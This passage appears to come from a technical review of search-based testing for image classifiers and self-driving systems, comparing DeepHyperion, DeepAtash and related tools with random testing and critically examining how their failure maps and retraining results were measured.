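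Filling the grid, however, is the stated purpose. A developer who has decided that boldness and rotation matter wants to know how the classifier behaves at every combination of the two, and can reasonably choose the tool that covers the most combinations. In the 2021 paper, Zohdinasab and colleagues also point to the total number of failures, which doesn't depend on the size of the grid. This answers the worry about cell size, but DeepJanus's discarded inputs were treated differently in those totals.

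The cell count therefore supports the claim that DeepHyperion covers the chosen features better, but it is weaker evidence that DeepHyperion finds more varied failures in general. A researcher could test the broader claim by measuring variety along a feature that no tool had used, such as direction coverage, which was available for roads.

The time budgets also differ, which the tables don't show. DeepHyperion needs a separate run for each pair of features, while the results of a single DeepJanus run can be placed on every map. Covering all three maps for digits takes three hours with DeepHyperion and one with DeepJanus.

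### The missing random baseline

Both DeepHyperion papers compare illumination search with other search methods, but neither compares it with a random generator. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of its success depends on searching rather than generating inputs at random.

Random testing could be competitive on roads like these. In the Donkey simulator, the networks that Biagiola and colleagues had trained on plain images failed on 16% to 48% of random roads, so about 300 random drives would produce 48 to 144 failures. DeepHyperion averaged 140 to 213 in 2021, and DeepJanus returned 5. These numbers give reason to doubt that a random generator would have found few failures in the DeepHyperion experiments, but they don't predict how many it would have found, because the networks, simulator and roads were different.

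With structural maps, a tester could use even less computation by generating a million random roads, sorting them into cells without driving them, and then driving one from each cell. This method needs no search or feedback from the car, and it would fill every cell that the generator can reach. DeepHyperion's driving maps would have to outperform it, not just plain random testing, to show that the search is worth its complexity.

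For digits, random testing needs a different setup because the MNIST test set contains only 892 fives. A suitable control would start from the same seeds and apply the same mutations, but randomly choose which inputs to keep. Any advantage for DeepHyperion would then come from its map and its fitness function.

### MAP-Elites against random testing

Direct evidence comes from other tasks. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared MAP-Elites with random testing on three programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on rewards. One program lands a spacecraft, one walks a two-legged robot over obstacles, and one drives a taxi on a grid. Each test was a starting situation, such as the initial push on the spacecraft or the sequence of obstacles in front of the robot.

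Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They sorted the results into a 50-by-50 map of behavioral features. For the spacecraft, the features were its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. Fitness was the total reward the program collected, which the search minimized.

| Task | Failures, compared with random testing | Filled cells | Failing cells |
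|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | up to 206% more | 14% more | 189% more |
| Walking robot | 30% more | about 8% more | no significant difference |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 7% more | no significant difference |

MAP-Elites found more failures in all three tasks but clearly found more kinds of failure in only one. The difference was clearest for the walking robot. The search made it fall 30% more often, but most of the additional falls were in cells where random testing had also found falls.

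Even for the spacecraft, the variety of failures depended on how Mazouni and colleagues measured it. To check the cell counts, they also measured how spread out the final states of the failed runs were, using each state's average distance to its three nearest neighbors. By this measure, the failures from MAP-Elites and a related method were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but later hit the same edge of the landscape. The map counted these as different failures because its axes described the first contact with the ground, even though the final states were nearly the same.

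The choice of axes also affected how many failures were found. For the walking robot, MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with all four pairs of axes, but its advantage fell from 30% to as little as 11.5% with some pairs.

In the same study, Mazouni and colleagues also tried two specialized searches, and both found fewer failures than random testing for the taxi. Novelty Search, which looks only for new behavior and ignores how badly the program did, found 56% more failures than random testing for the walking robot but 23% fewer for the taxi, and its results varied much more between runs. This helps explain why MAP-Elites combines variety with fitness. MDPFuzz, a tool built for testing such programs, found 17% more failures than random testing for the robot, about the same number for the spacecraft and 27% fewer for the taxi.

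These tasks differ from lane keeping in ways that could help either method. They allow 5,000 tests, more than 16 times as many as a ten-hour driving run. This gives random testing more chances to reach rare cells, but also gives a search more time to learn. Two numbers describe the spacecraft's starting situation, while 15 describe the robot's. Random sampling usually gets weaker as the number of dimensions grows, but the search gained the most variety in the task with the fewest dimensions.

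### More failures without more kinds

Research on ordinary software found a similar pattern before DeepHyperion. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways of generating text strings for tests, using a map of string length and number of digits. Hill climbing, which keeps making small changes that improve the result, covered the map well, but methods based on random resampling covered it about as well. Hill climbing did better than the simplest random method in one corner of the map, where short and medium-length strings contained only digits, because a random generator seldom makes such strings.

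*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tested five applications built on language models, using a search that also rewarded varied tests. The search found substantially more failures than random sampling, but each method reached 78% of the failure clusters on average. Random sampling did better on two applications, and the search matched or beat it on the other three.

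A search that finds many more failures may not find more kinds of failure. One reason is that most of the common kinds turn up early under any method, and a search can then produce hundreds of variations on them.

### Tests of full driving systems

Lane keeping on an empty road is a small part of driving. Baidu's Apollo also has to locate itself, detect other road users and plan a path among them. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, with 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each scene.

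PToP chooses where these road users start. It first generates random candidate scenes and picks the one farthest from all those it has already run. A small network then estimates how dangerous each starting position is, and PToP moves the road users toward more dangerous positions while pushing them apart so they don't all end up in the same place. During the drive, an existing method called KING steers them toward a collision.

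A run counted as a failure if the car hit something, crossed a solid lane marking, ran a red light, or stood still for more than 15 seconds when it could have continued. Liang and colleagues gave each method 400 runs per town, which took about six hours, and repeated this four times.

The experiments include one version with random starting positions and another with positions chosen by a genetic algorithm. KING controlled the road users in both, so the comparison shows what searching over starting positions adds.

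| CARLA town | Failures: random start | Failures: genetic | Failures: PToP | Places: random start | Places: genetic | Places: PToP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 21.0% | 20.7% | 23.1% | 25.3% | 25.5% | 31.2% |
| Town 4 | 15.2% | 14.4% | 18.3% | 15.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% |
| Town 7 | 26.1% | 27.3% | 30.1% | 75.2% | 59.2% | 79.7% |
| Town 10 | 17.1% | 18.5% | 19.8% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 63.5% |

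"Places" is the share of a town's possible starting points that road users near the car had occupied in failing runs.

Averaged over the four towns, the car failed in 20.2% of runs with the genetic algorithm, hardly more than the 19.9% with random starting positions. In Town 7, the genetic algorithm's failures came from far fewer places. Liang and colleagues attribute such results to genetic algorithms carrying successful positions over into later scenes, which then cluster around a few dangerous arrangements.

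PToP raised the average failure rate to 22.8%, about 12 more failures per 400 runs than with random starting positions. With only four repetitions, the reported difference was statistically significant in Towns 4 and 10. The paper's results for Town 1 are inconsistent. Its results table shows PToP two percentage points ahead of random starts, but the confidence interval from its significance test is centered on a small advantage for random starts.

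The number of places doesn't measure kinds of failure the way a feature map does. If the car hits a cyclist who cuts in front of it at each of 20 junctions, the failures come from many places but may all have the same cause. The count also tends to rise with the number of failures, because each failure can add new places.

Genetic search did better in earlier work on Apollo. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), AV-Fuzzer, which uses a genetic algorithm to change how other road users move, found a broader range of serious safety violations than random fuzzing. The results may differ because the genetic algorithm in the experiments by Liang and colleagues set the starting positions, which could add less danger because KING already made the traffic dangerous in every version.

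### Grouping failures after the search

A tester can also search first and sort the failures later. *Dynasto*, the study of two-car highway scenes, does this in four steps:

1. Convert each failing run into a list of event codes, one for each time step. For example, 6 means that the other car cuts in, 7 means that it brakes in the same lane, 999 is the collision, and 0 means that nothing notable happened.
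2. Count how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one list into another. This number, d, is the distance between two failures.
3. Link each failure to its nearest neighbors, and give each link a strength of 1/(1 + d).
4. Use an algorithm called Leiden to find groups with many strong links inside them and few links to other groups.

The lists (0, 6, 0, 7, 999) and (0, 6, 7, 7, 999) differ by one substitution, so their distance is 1 and their link strength is 0.5. In both, the other car cuts in and brakes before the crash, so the lists should fall in the same group even if the cars' exact positions and speeds differed.

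For each of the two driving programs, this procedure sorted about 200 failures into about 12 groups. The researchers then watched videos from the groups and described what had gone wrong. In some groups, the tested car changed lanes when another car was right beside it. In others, it failed to brake for a slowing car, or it cut in with too little room.

The tester doesn't need to choose axes before the search, so a kind of failure that nobody expected can still form its own group. But people have to choose the events, and a failure whose cause isn't among them may end up in the wrong group. The coding can also give different combinations of events the same number, because the program adds the codes of events that occur at the same moment. A cut-in while braking in the same lane gives 6 + 7 = 13, and moving out of the lane while braking in a different lane gives 5 + 8 = 13, although the paper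 states that adding the codes causes no ambiguity.

The number of groups depends on the settings, just as the number of failing cells depends on the grid. The researchers chose how many neighbors to link using about 100 scenes they had already sorted into seven groups. A tool that finds more failures may also get more groups simply because the algorithm has more points to divide.

The study compared two ways for the tool to pick new starting positions when it replays earlier maneuvers, with a genetic algorithm or at random. Each method had a budget of 4,000 test runs, with at least ten repetitions. The genetic algorithm found significantly more failures for both driving programs, including 31% more for one of them. It also produced about 10% more groups on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only the starting positions were random, since both versions used maneuvers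 that a trained adversary had learned.

Unlike a feature map, the groups contain only failures. They can show a developer that the car often fails when another car cuts in and brakes, but not how often it handles the same situation safely. To learn that, a tester would have to convert the successful runs into event lists as well.

Developers can also use a feature map to sort the results of another kind of search. Sorokin and colleagues used one to tune MultiSim, which doesn't search by cell. They counted how many cells its roads covered and used the count to decide how different a new road must be from those already saved. This gives the developer a readable map without tying the search to the map's axes, but some cells may stay empty that DeepHyperion would have filled.

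### Finding out where failures lie

Random tests give unbiased results, but if failures are rare, a random sample may contain too few to show where they occur. For example, if a car fails on one road in 1,000, then 300 random drives will most likely produce no failures.

*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) measured this effect by trying to reconstruct the dangerous regions of a driving scenario from two sets of tests, one from an optimizing search and one from random sampling. The search tests gave a better reconstruction, particularly when the scenario had four adjustable dimensions. In that case, the reconstruction from random tests had an F2 score of only 0.029, because those tests had found almost no failures. F2 is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and penalizes missed failures more than false alarms.

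A search can locate rare failures that random testing would miss. Testers can then draw a fresh random sample from the region the search finds to measure how often failures occur there.

A tester may not need a search when a program can set the map's axes directly. *TestifAI* tests image and text classifiers under combinations of distortions, such as blur, contrast and scale. Three distortions with six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. One has no distortion, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The tool tests the classifier on the same labeled inputs under each combination of one or two distortions, then trains a random forest to predict the results for the 125 combinations of three.

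If distortions acted independently, a tester could predict a classifier's accuracy on a combination by multiplying its accuracies on the individual distortions. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would give about 50% with all three. The random forest is useful because real distortions can interact. Across five classification tasks, its predictions for combinations of three and four distortions had an aggregate error below 7%, and the method ran the classifier 60% to 80% fewer times than full testing would. Errors for individual combinations can be larger than the aggregate, so a tester should still run any combination whose result matters.

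Every tested combination in this grid uses the same inputs, so the shares of correct answers are directly comparable, unlike the misbehavior probabilities on a DeepHyperion map. But the method works only if the tester can set the value on each axis, such as the amount of blur in an image. A tester can't set how much a car will vary its steering on a new road.

Search is still useful on such a grid if a tester wants only the worst combinations. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations that harm a system's performance a lot while changing the input as little as possible. It measured how quickly different methods found all the combinations with the best trade-off between these goals. In one case, its search scored 0.704, compared with 0.557 for a greedy search and 0.510 for testing in random order. Random testing would eventually cover every combination, so the search mainly saved time.

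## Using the map to extend training data and repair the system

A developer can also place training data on a feature map. For example, a program computes the boldness and rotation of every training image and marks the cells where the images belong. The developer can then compare this map with one from a search to see which failures involve kinds of input that the training data lacked and which involve kinds it included.

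### Placing the training data on the map

Zohdinasab and colleagues made this comparison for DeepHyperion-CS. If F is the set of filled cells on a map and M is the set of cells that contain a failure, they count

new filled cells = |F_search \ F_train|

new failing cells = |M_search \ M_train|

where the backslash removes the cells that also occur in the second set. A new failing cell is uncovered if it contains no training example. It is covered if it contains training examples and the system handled all of them correctly.

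Suppose the training images fill cells A, B and C, and the classifier gets one of the images in C wrong. A search fills cells A to E and finds failures in B, C and D. The newly filled cells are D and E. The new failing cells are B, which is covered by the training images, and D, which is uncovered. C doesn't count as new because its failure was already known.

The table shows the average number of new failing cells per run.

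| System | Feature pair | Uncovered | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Discontinuity, boldness | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Digits | Rotation, boldness | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Digits | Rotation, discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |
| Driving | Mean lateral position, steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Driving | Mean lateral position, turn count | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Driving | Steering variation, maximum curvature | 12.1 | 0.0 |

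DeepHyperion-CS found failures in 101 cells of the map of discontinuity and boldness that contained none of MNIST's 60,000 training images. It also found failures in 61 cells where the classifier had labeled every training image correctly.

The figures for rotation and boldness are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports more than 200 failing cells per run on that map. If only 39 of those cells were new, over 160 must already have contained a misclassified training image, which would require an error rate of at least 0.27% on the training images. The reported error rate on the test images is 0.2%, and networks usually make fewer mistakes on the images they trained on.

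The driving network learned from only 20 roads, which can fill at most 20 cells of the map. Almost any collection of new roads would fill many more. The paper's largest reported increase, 200% more filled cells for steering variation and curvature, therefore mainly reflects how little of the map the training roads covered.

On a map with a behavioral axis, a road's cell also depends on which driver drove it, and the autopilot drove the training roads. If those drives were also used to place the training roads on the map, part of the gap between the two sets of cells comes from differences between the two drivers. This could help explain why none of the 12 new failing cells for steering variation and curvature was covered.

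### A passing example does not clear its cell

Collecting new data only for the empty cells of the training map would miss the 61 covered cells. Inputs in the same cell can differ in ways the axes don't measure, such as whether a five has a closed loop. In a covered cell, it therefore helps to compare the failing input with the training examples that passed, because the difference may suggest a new axis.

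Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that failures are harder to expose in covered cells than in uncovered ones, because the search generally found fewer there. But the counts also depend on how many cells of each kind exist. On the map of mean lateral position and turn count, the search found new failures in an average of 9.5 covered cells. The training roads cover at most 20 cells, so this is nearly half of the covered cells, or more if some roads shared a cell.

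The comparison of maps showed where new training data could be added, but Zohdinasab and colleagues did not retrain either system to see whether such data would help.

### Generating many failures for one cell

A feature map keeps one input per cell, which is too little to retrain on. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) presents a search that generates many different failures for a single cell chosen by the developer. It is designed for cases where the data in use differ from the data in development. For example, if a digit reader starts receiving mail from a region where people write thin, left-leaning fives, its developer needs more such fives. DeepHyperion-CS would spread its one-hour run over hundreds of other cells.

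DeepAtash has three objectives:

- Minimize the distance to the target cell.
- Minimize fitness, which DeepAtash computes for digits in the same way as DeepHyperion-CS.
- Maximize sparseness, the distance to the most similar input saved so far.

For an axis on which the target cell runs from l to u, with width s = u − l, the distance of an input with feature value f is

⌈(l − f)/s⌉ if f is below l, 0 if f is inside the cell, and ⌈(f − u)/s⌉ if f is above u

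where the brackets mean rounding up. The program adds the distances on all axes. Suppose the target cell runs from 2 to 6 on one axis and from 6 to 8 on the other, and an input has the values 8 and 3. Its distance is ⌈2/4⌉ + ⌈3/2⌉ = 1 + 2 = 3 cells.

The program saves inputs from the target cell and its direct neighbors in an archive of up to 81 digits. Once the archive is full, a new input can replace the worst saved one if it is closer to the target. If they are equally close, the one with the lower fitness stays, and if that is also equal, the one with the higher sparseness stays. In each round, the program replaces a few of the worst candidates with new ones made from unused seeds so the search doesn't get stuck. At the end, it returns only the failures.

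Zohdinasab and colleagues tested DeepAtash on handwritten fives and on film reviews that a network sorts into positive and negative. To change a review, DeepAtash replaces a word with a synonym, adds a synonym after an adjective ("good and fine"), or repeats a sentence. They report that they checked a set of the generated inputs by hand and found every label still correct.

They compared six versions of the tool. One search strategy optimized only the distance to the target, while the other used NSGA-II to optimize all three objectives. They ran each strategy with three ways of measuring the difference between inputs: from raw pixels or letters, from heat maps, and from compressed codes produced by a neural network. NSGA-II with compressed codes did best overall. Heat maps generally gave the least varied failures, possibly because computing them used up search time.

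### DeepAtash against DeepHyperion-CS

For the comparison, Zohdinasab and colleagues chose three target cells per feature pair from the misbehavior probability maps of DeepHyperion-CS: one high-confidence failing cell, one filled cell with a misbehavior probability of at most 0.8, and one blank cell next to a filled one. Each run lasted an hour. The table shows the average number of failures inside the target cell across each system's three feature pairs.

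| Target cell | Digits: DeepAtash | Digits: DeepHyperion-CS | Reviews: DeepAtash | Reviews: DeepHyperion-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence failing cell | 21.2 | 2.5 | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| Other filled cell | 13.3 | 1.6 | 19.7 | 2.7 |
| Blank cell | 13.4 | 0 | 12.1 | 0 |

DeepAtash clearly did better on average, and it found failures in cells that had been blank.

However, the choice of target cells widened the gap. Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the blank cells because DeepHyperion-CS had left them blank, so its zeros there are expected. Among the filled cells, they picked only those with fewer inputs than average. DeepAtash also needs another hour for each cell, while DeepHyperion-CS maps more than 200 failing cells in one hour.

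The paper states that DeepAtash did better for every target, but its results table has exceptions. For discontinuity and rotation, DeepHyperion-CS found 2.4 failures in the high-confidence cell and DeepAtash found 1.2. The comparison omits random testing. Zohdinasab explains that random techniques produce few or no inputs in a given cell. This is plausible for one cell among hundreds, but even a count of zero would have been a useful baseline.

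### Retraining on the targeted failures

Zohdinasab and colleagues then split the failures for each feature pair in half. They added one half to the original training data, trained the network for five or six more passes, and tested it on the other half. Before this extra training, accuracy on the held-out failures was 0%, as with DeepTheia.

| System and feature pair | Original test data: before | Original test data: after | Held-out failures: after |
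|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: discontinuity, boldness | 99.11% | 99.23% | 99.92% |
| Digits: discontinuity, rotation | 99.11% | 99.24% | 99.65% |
| Digits: rotation, boldness | 99.11% | 99.23% | 99.02% |
| Reviews: negative words, positive words | 88.19% | 89.58% | 98.36% |
| Reviews: negative words, verbs | 88.19% | 89.56% | 99.47% |
| Reviews: positive words, verbs | 88.19% | 89.56% | 97.35% |

The networks learned to handle nearly all held-out failures and improved slightly on the original test data. Zohdinasab and colleagues call the improvement surprising and suggest that training on unusual inputs helped the networks generalize.

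The additional training passes could also have caused the gains. The reported comparison doesn't include a network that received the same extra passes without the new inputs, so it can't separate the two explanations. The gains were almost identical across feature pairs even though the new inputs were different each time, which would fit an effect of the extra passes.

The original test data are also a compromised check, because DeepAtash uses test images and test reviews as seeds. The retrained networks were therefore trained on slightly altered copies of some test items, with the correct labels. For digits, the gain is 12 or 13 images out of 10,000, and these copies could account for part of it. For reviews, the largest gain is about 350 out of 25,000. Each retraining appears, from the description, to have used the failures from a single run, which would add at most about 45 altered reviews.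 If so, the copies can't directly explain most of that gain.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also did not retrain a network on an equal number of failures from DeepHyperion-CS. The results show that the networks could learn from failures in the chosen cells, but not whether targeting those cells repairs a system better than adding failures from all over the map.

### The driving version

DeepAtash needs thousands of tests to home in on a cell, which is too many for a driving simulator. Zohdinasab (2024) describes a version for driving, DeepAtash-LR, which replaces most of the simulated drives with predictions. (LR stands for linear regression.) At the start of a run, the program simulates every road and records the results. It then fits a formula of the form

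ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

where the x values describe a road, ŷ is the prediction, and the program chooses the β values that minimize the squared error on the roads simulated so far. There is one formula each for fitness, steering variation and mean lateral position. From then on, the program simulates a road only if the predictions make it a candidate for the archive.

The paper defines mean lateral position as the average distance between the car's center and the margins of the right lane, which suggests that low values mean driving near the edge.

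The formula for predicting fitness was off by 0.31 on average, a large error given that fitness can't exceed half the lane width and failure begins at zero. A small neural network was off by only 0.21, but it predicted mean lateral position far worse, and Zohdinasab chose the linear formulas. Simulating every candidate before it enters the archive keeps bad predictions out of the final results, but it can't recover failing roads that were wrongly excluded based on the formulas' predictions.

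Without the formulas, DeepAtash found no failures in or next to any of three target cells in ten-hour runs. With NSGA-II, DeepAtash-LR found an average of 1.7 to 6.4 failures inside those cells. Over all eight target cells, it averaged 3.8 failures per run inside the target, compared with 0.06 for DeepHyperion-CS. But each failing road took more than two and a half hours of the simulation budget, and for one blank cell the tool found failures only in neighboring cells.

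Zohdinasab retrained the model on the original training data and 80% of the failing roads, and kept the other 20% for testing. In the table, steering error is the mean absolute difference from the correct steering angle on recorded images. Success is the share of roads the car finished without leaving its lane. The original test roads are ten random roads.

| Feature pair | Steering error, original roads | Success, original roads | Steering error, held-out failures | Success, held-out failures |
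|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, mean lateral position | 0.0245 → 0.0186 | 100% → 99% | 0.1035 → 0.0797 | 0% → 75% |
| Curvature, turn count | 0.0245 → 0.0192 | 100% → 93% | 0.1499 → 0.1026 | 0% → 57% |
| Turn count, steering variation | 0.0245 → 0.0193 | 100% → 100% | 0.1219 → 0.1012 | 0% → 58% |

The car learned to drive more than half of the held-out roads, which is an improvement but far from the near-perfect results for digits. The held-out sets were probably very small, because a run found about five failing roads in or next to a target cell, and holding out a fifth of them leaves one road.

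### Judging and selecting tests

Feature maps have also helped testers choose tests and judge whether a test set is adequate. As an example of choosing tests, Zohdinasab and colleagues cite SALVO, a 2021 tool that generates varied tests for self-driving cars from existing road maps. A feature map can also reduce the time spent rerunning tests after each change to the network. Driving 1,000 recorded roads at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, but if those roads fill 60 cells of a structural map, driving one road per cell takes two hours.

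The road-generator competition in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, which maps lane departures, has been cited as an example of using a map to judge test adequacy. A tester can apply the same idea to an existing test set by comparing the cells it fills with those a search can fill. On the map of discontinuity and boldness, the fives in the MNIST test set leave large gaps, and DeepHyperion-CS fills almost three times as many cells.

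Having at least one input in a cell is only a minimum requirement, though. By that measure, the MNIST training set looks adequate in 61 cells where the search still found failures. A stricter rule could require several inputs per cell, but even if the system passes all eight tests in a cell, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate there extends to 32%.

### How repair goes wrong

Retraining can damage a network's existing abilities. DeepAtash and DeepAtash-LR mix the original training data with the new failures to prevent this, but that may not have been enough in one of the driving experiments. After retraining on failures for curvature and turn count, the car's success rate on the original roads fell from 100% to 93%, even though its steering error on those roads fell by about a fifth. A developer who checked only steering error would have missed the drop in success rate.

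Zohdinasab describes the drop as minimal and the new score as statistically comparable to the perfect score before retraining. But ten roads are too few to rule out a serious problem, because a car that fails on 10% of random roads has a 35% chance of finishing ten in a row. DeepTheia's retraining of the pizza classifier also lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

A repair can also look better than it is when the training and held-out failures descend from the same seeds, as they probably did for DeepTheia's digits. Suppose five failing images are slight variations of one handwritten five. If a program randomly assigns each image to training or testing with equal probability, there is a 94% chance that both groups will contain at least one. DeepAtash reduces the problem by favoring varied failures and by avoiding seeds already represented in the archive when it brings in new candidates,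 but the reported split doesn't keep inputs from the same seed together. Assigning all the inputs from each seed to either training or testing would make the test stricter.

As with DeepTheia, the network may also have learned to give unusual inputs the label that all the failures share, which here is "5" or "positive". The results on the original test data make a large shift toward that label unlikely for ordinary inputs, but those data contain few unusual sixes or oddly worded negative reviews.

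Finally, retraining may move failures to other cells. A network retrained to classify thin, left-leaning fives correctly might start to misclassify bold ones. To detect this, a developer has to rerun the search on the retrained network with the same seeds, grid and time budget, because the held-out failures from the target cell don't include bold fives and the original test set may contain too few.

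Suppose the first map has 200 failing cells and the one made after retraining has 150. If 40 of those 150 cells had no failures before, 90 old failing cells have disappeared and 40 new ones have appeared. Some of these changes will be due to chance, because even two searches of the same network find different cells. The developer needs several runs before and after retraining, and should retest the old failing inputs directly. Structural axes work best for comparing the maps, since they don't depend on the network.

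Neither DeepAtash nor DeepAtash-LR publishes a map redrawn after retraining. DeepAtash, DeepAtash-LR and DeepTheia all evaluate the repair by performance on the original test data and the held-out failures, so their results can't show how many failures retraining removed from the whole map and how many it moved elsewhere.
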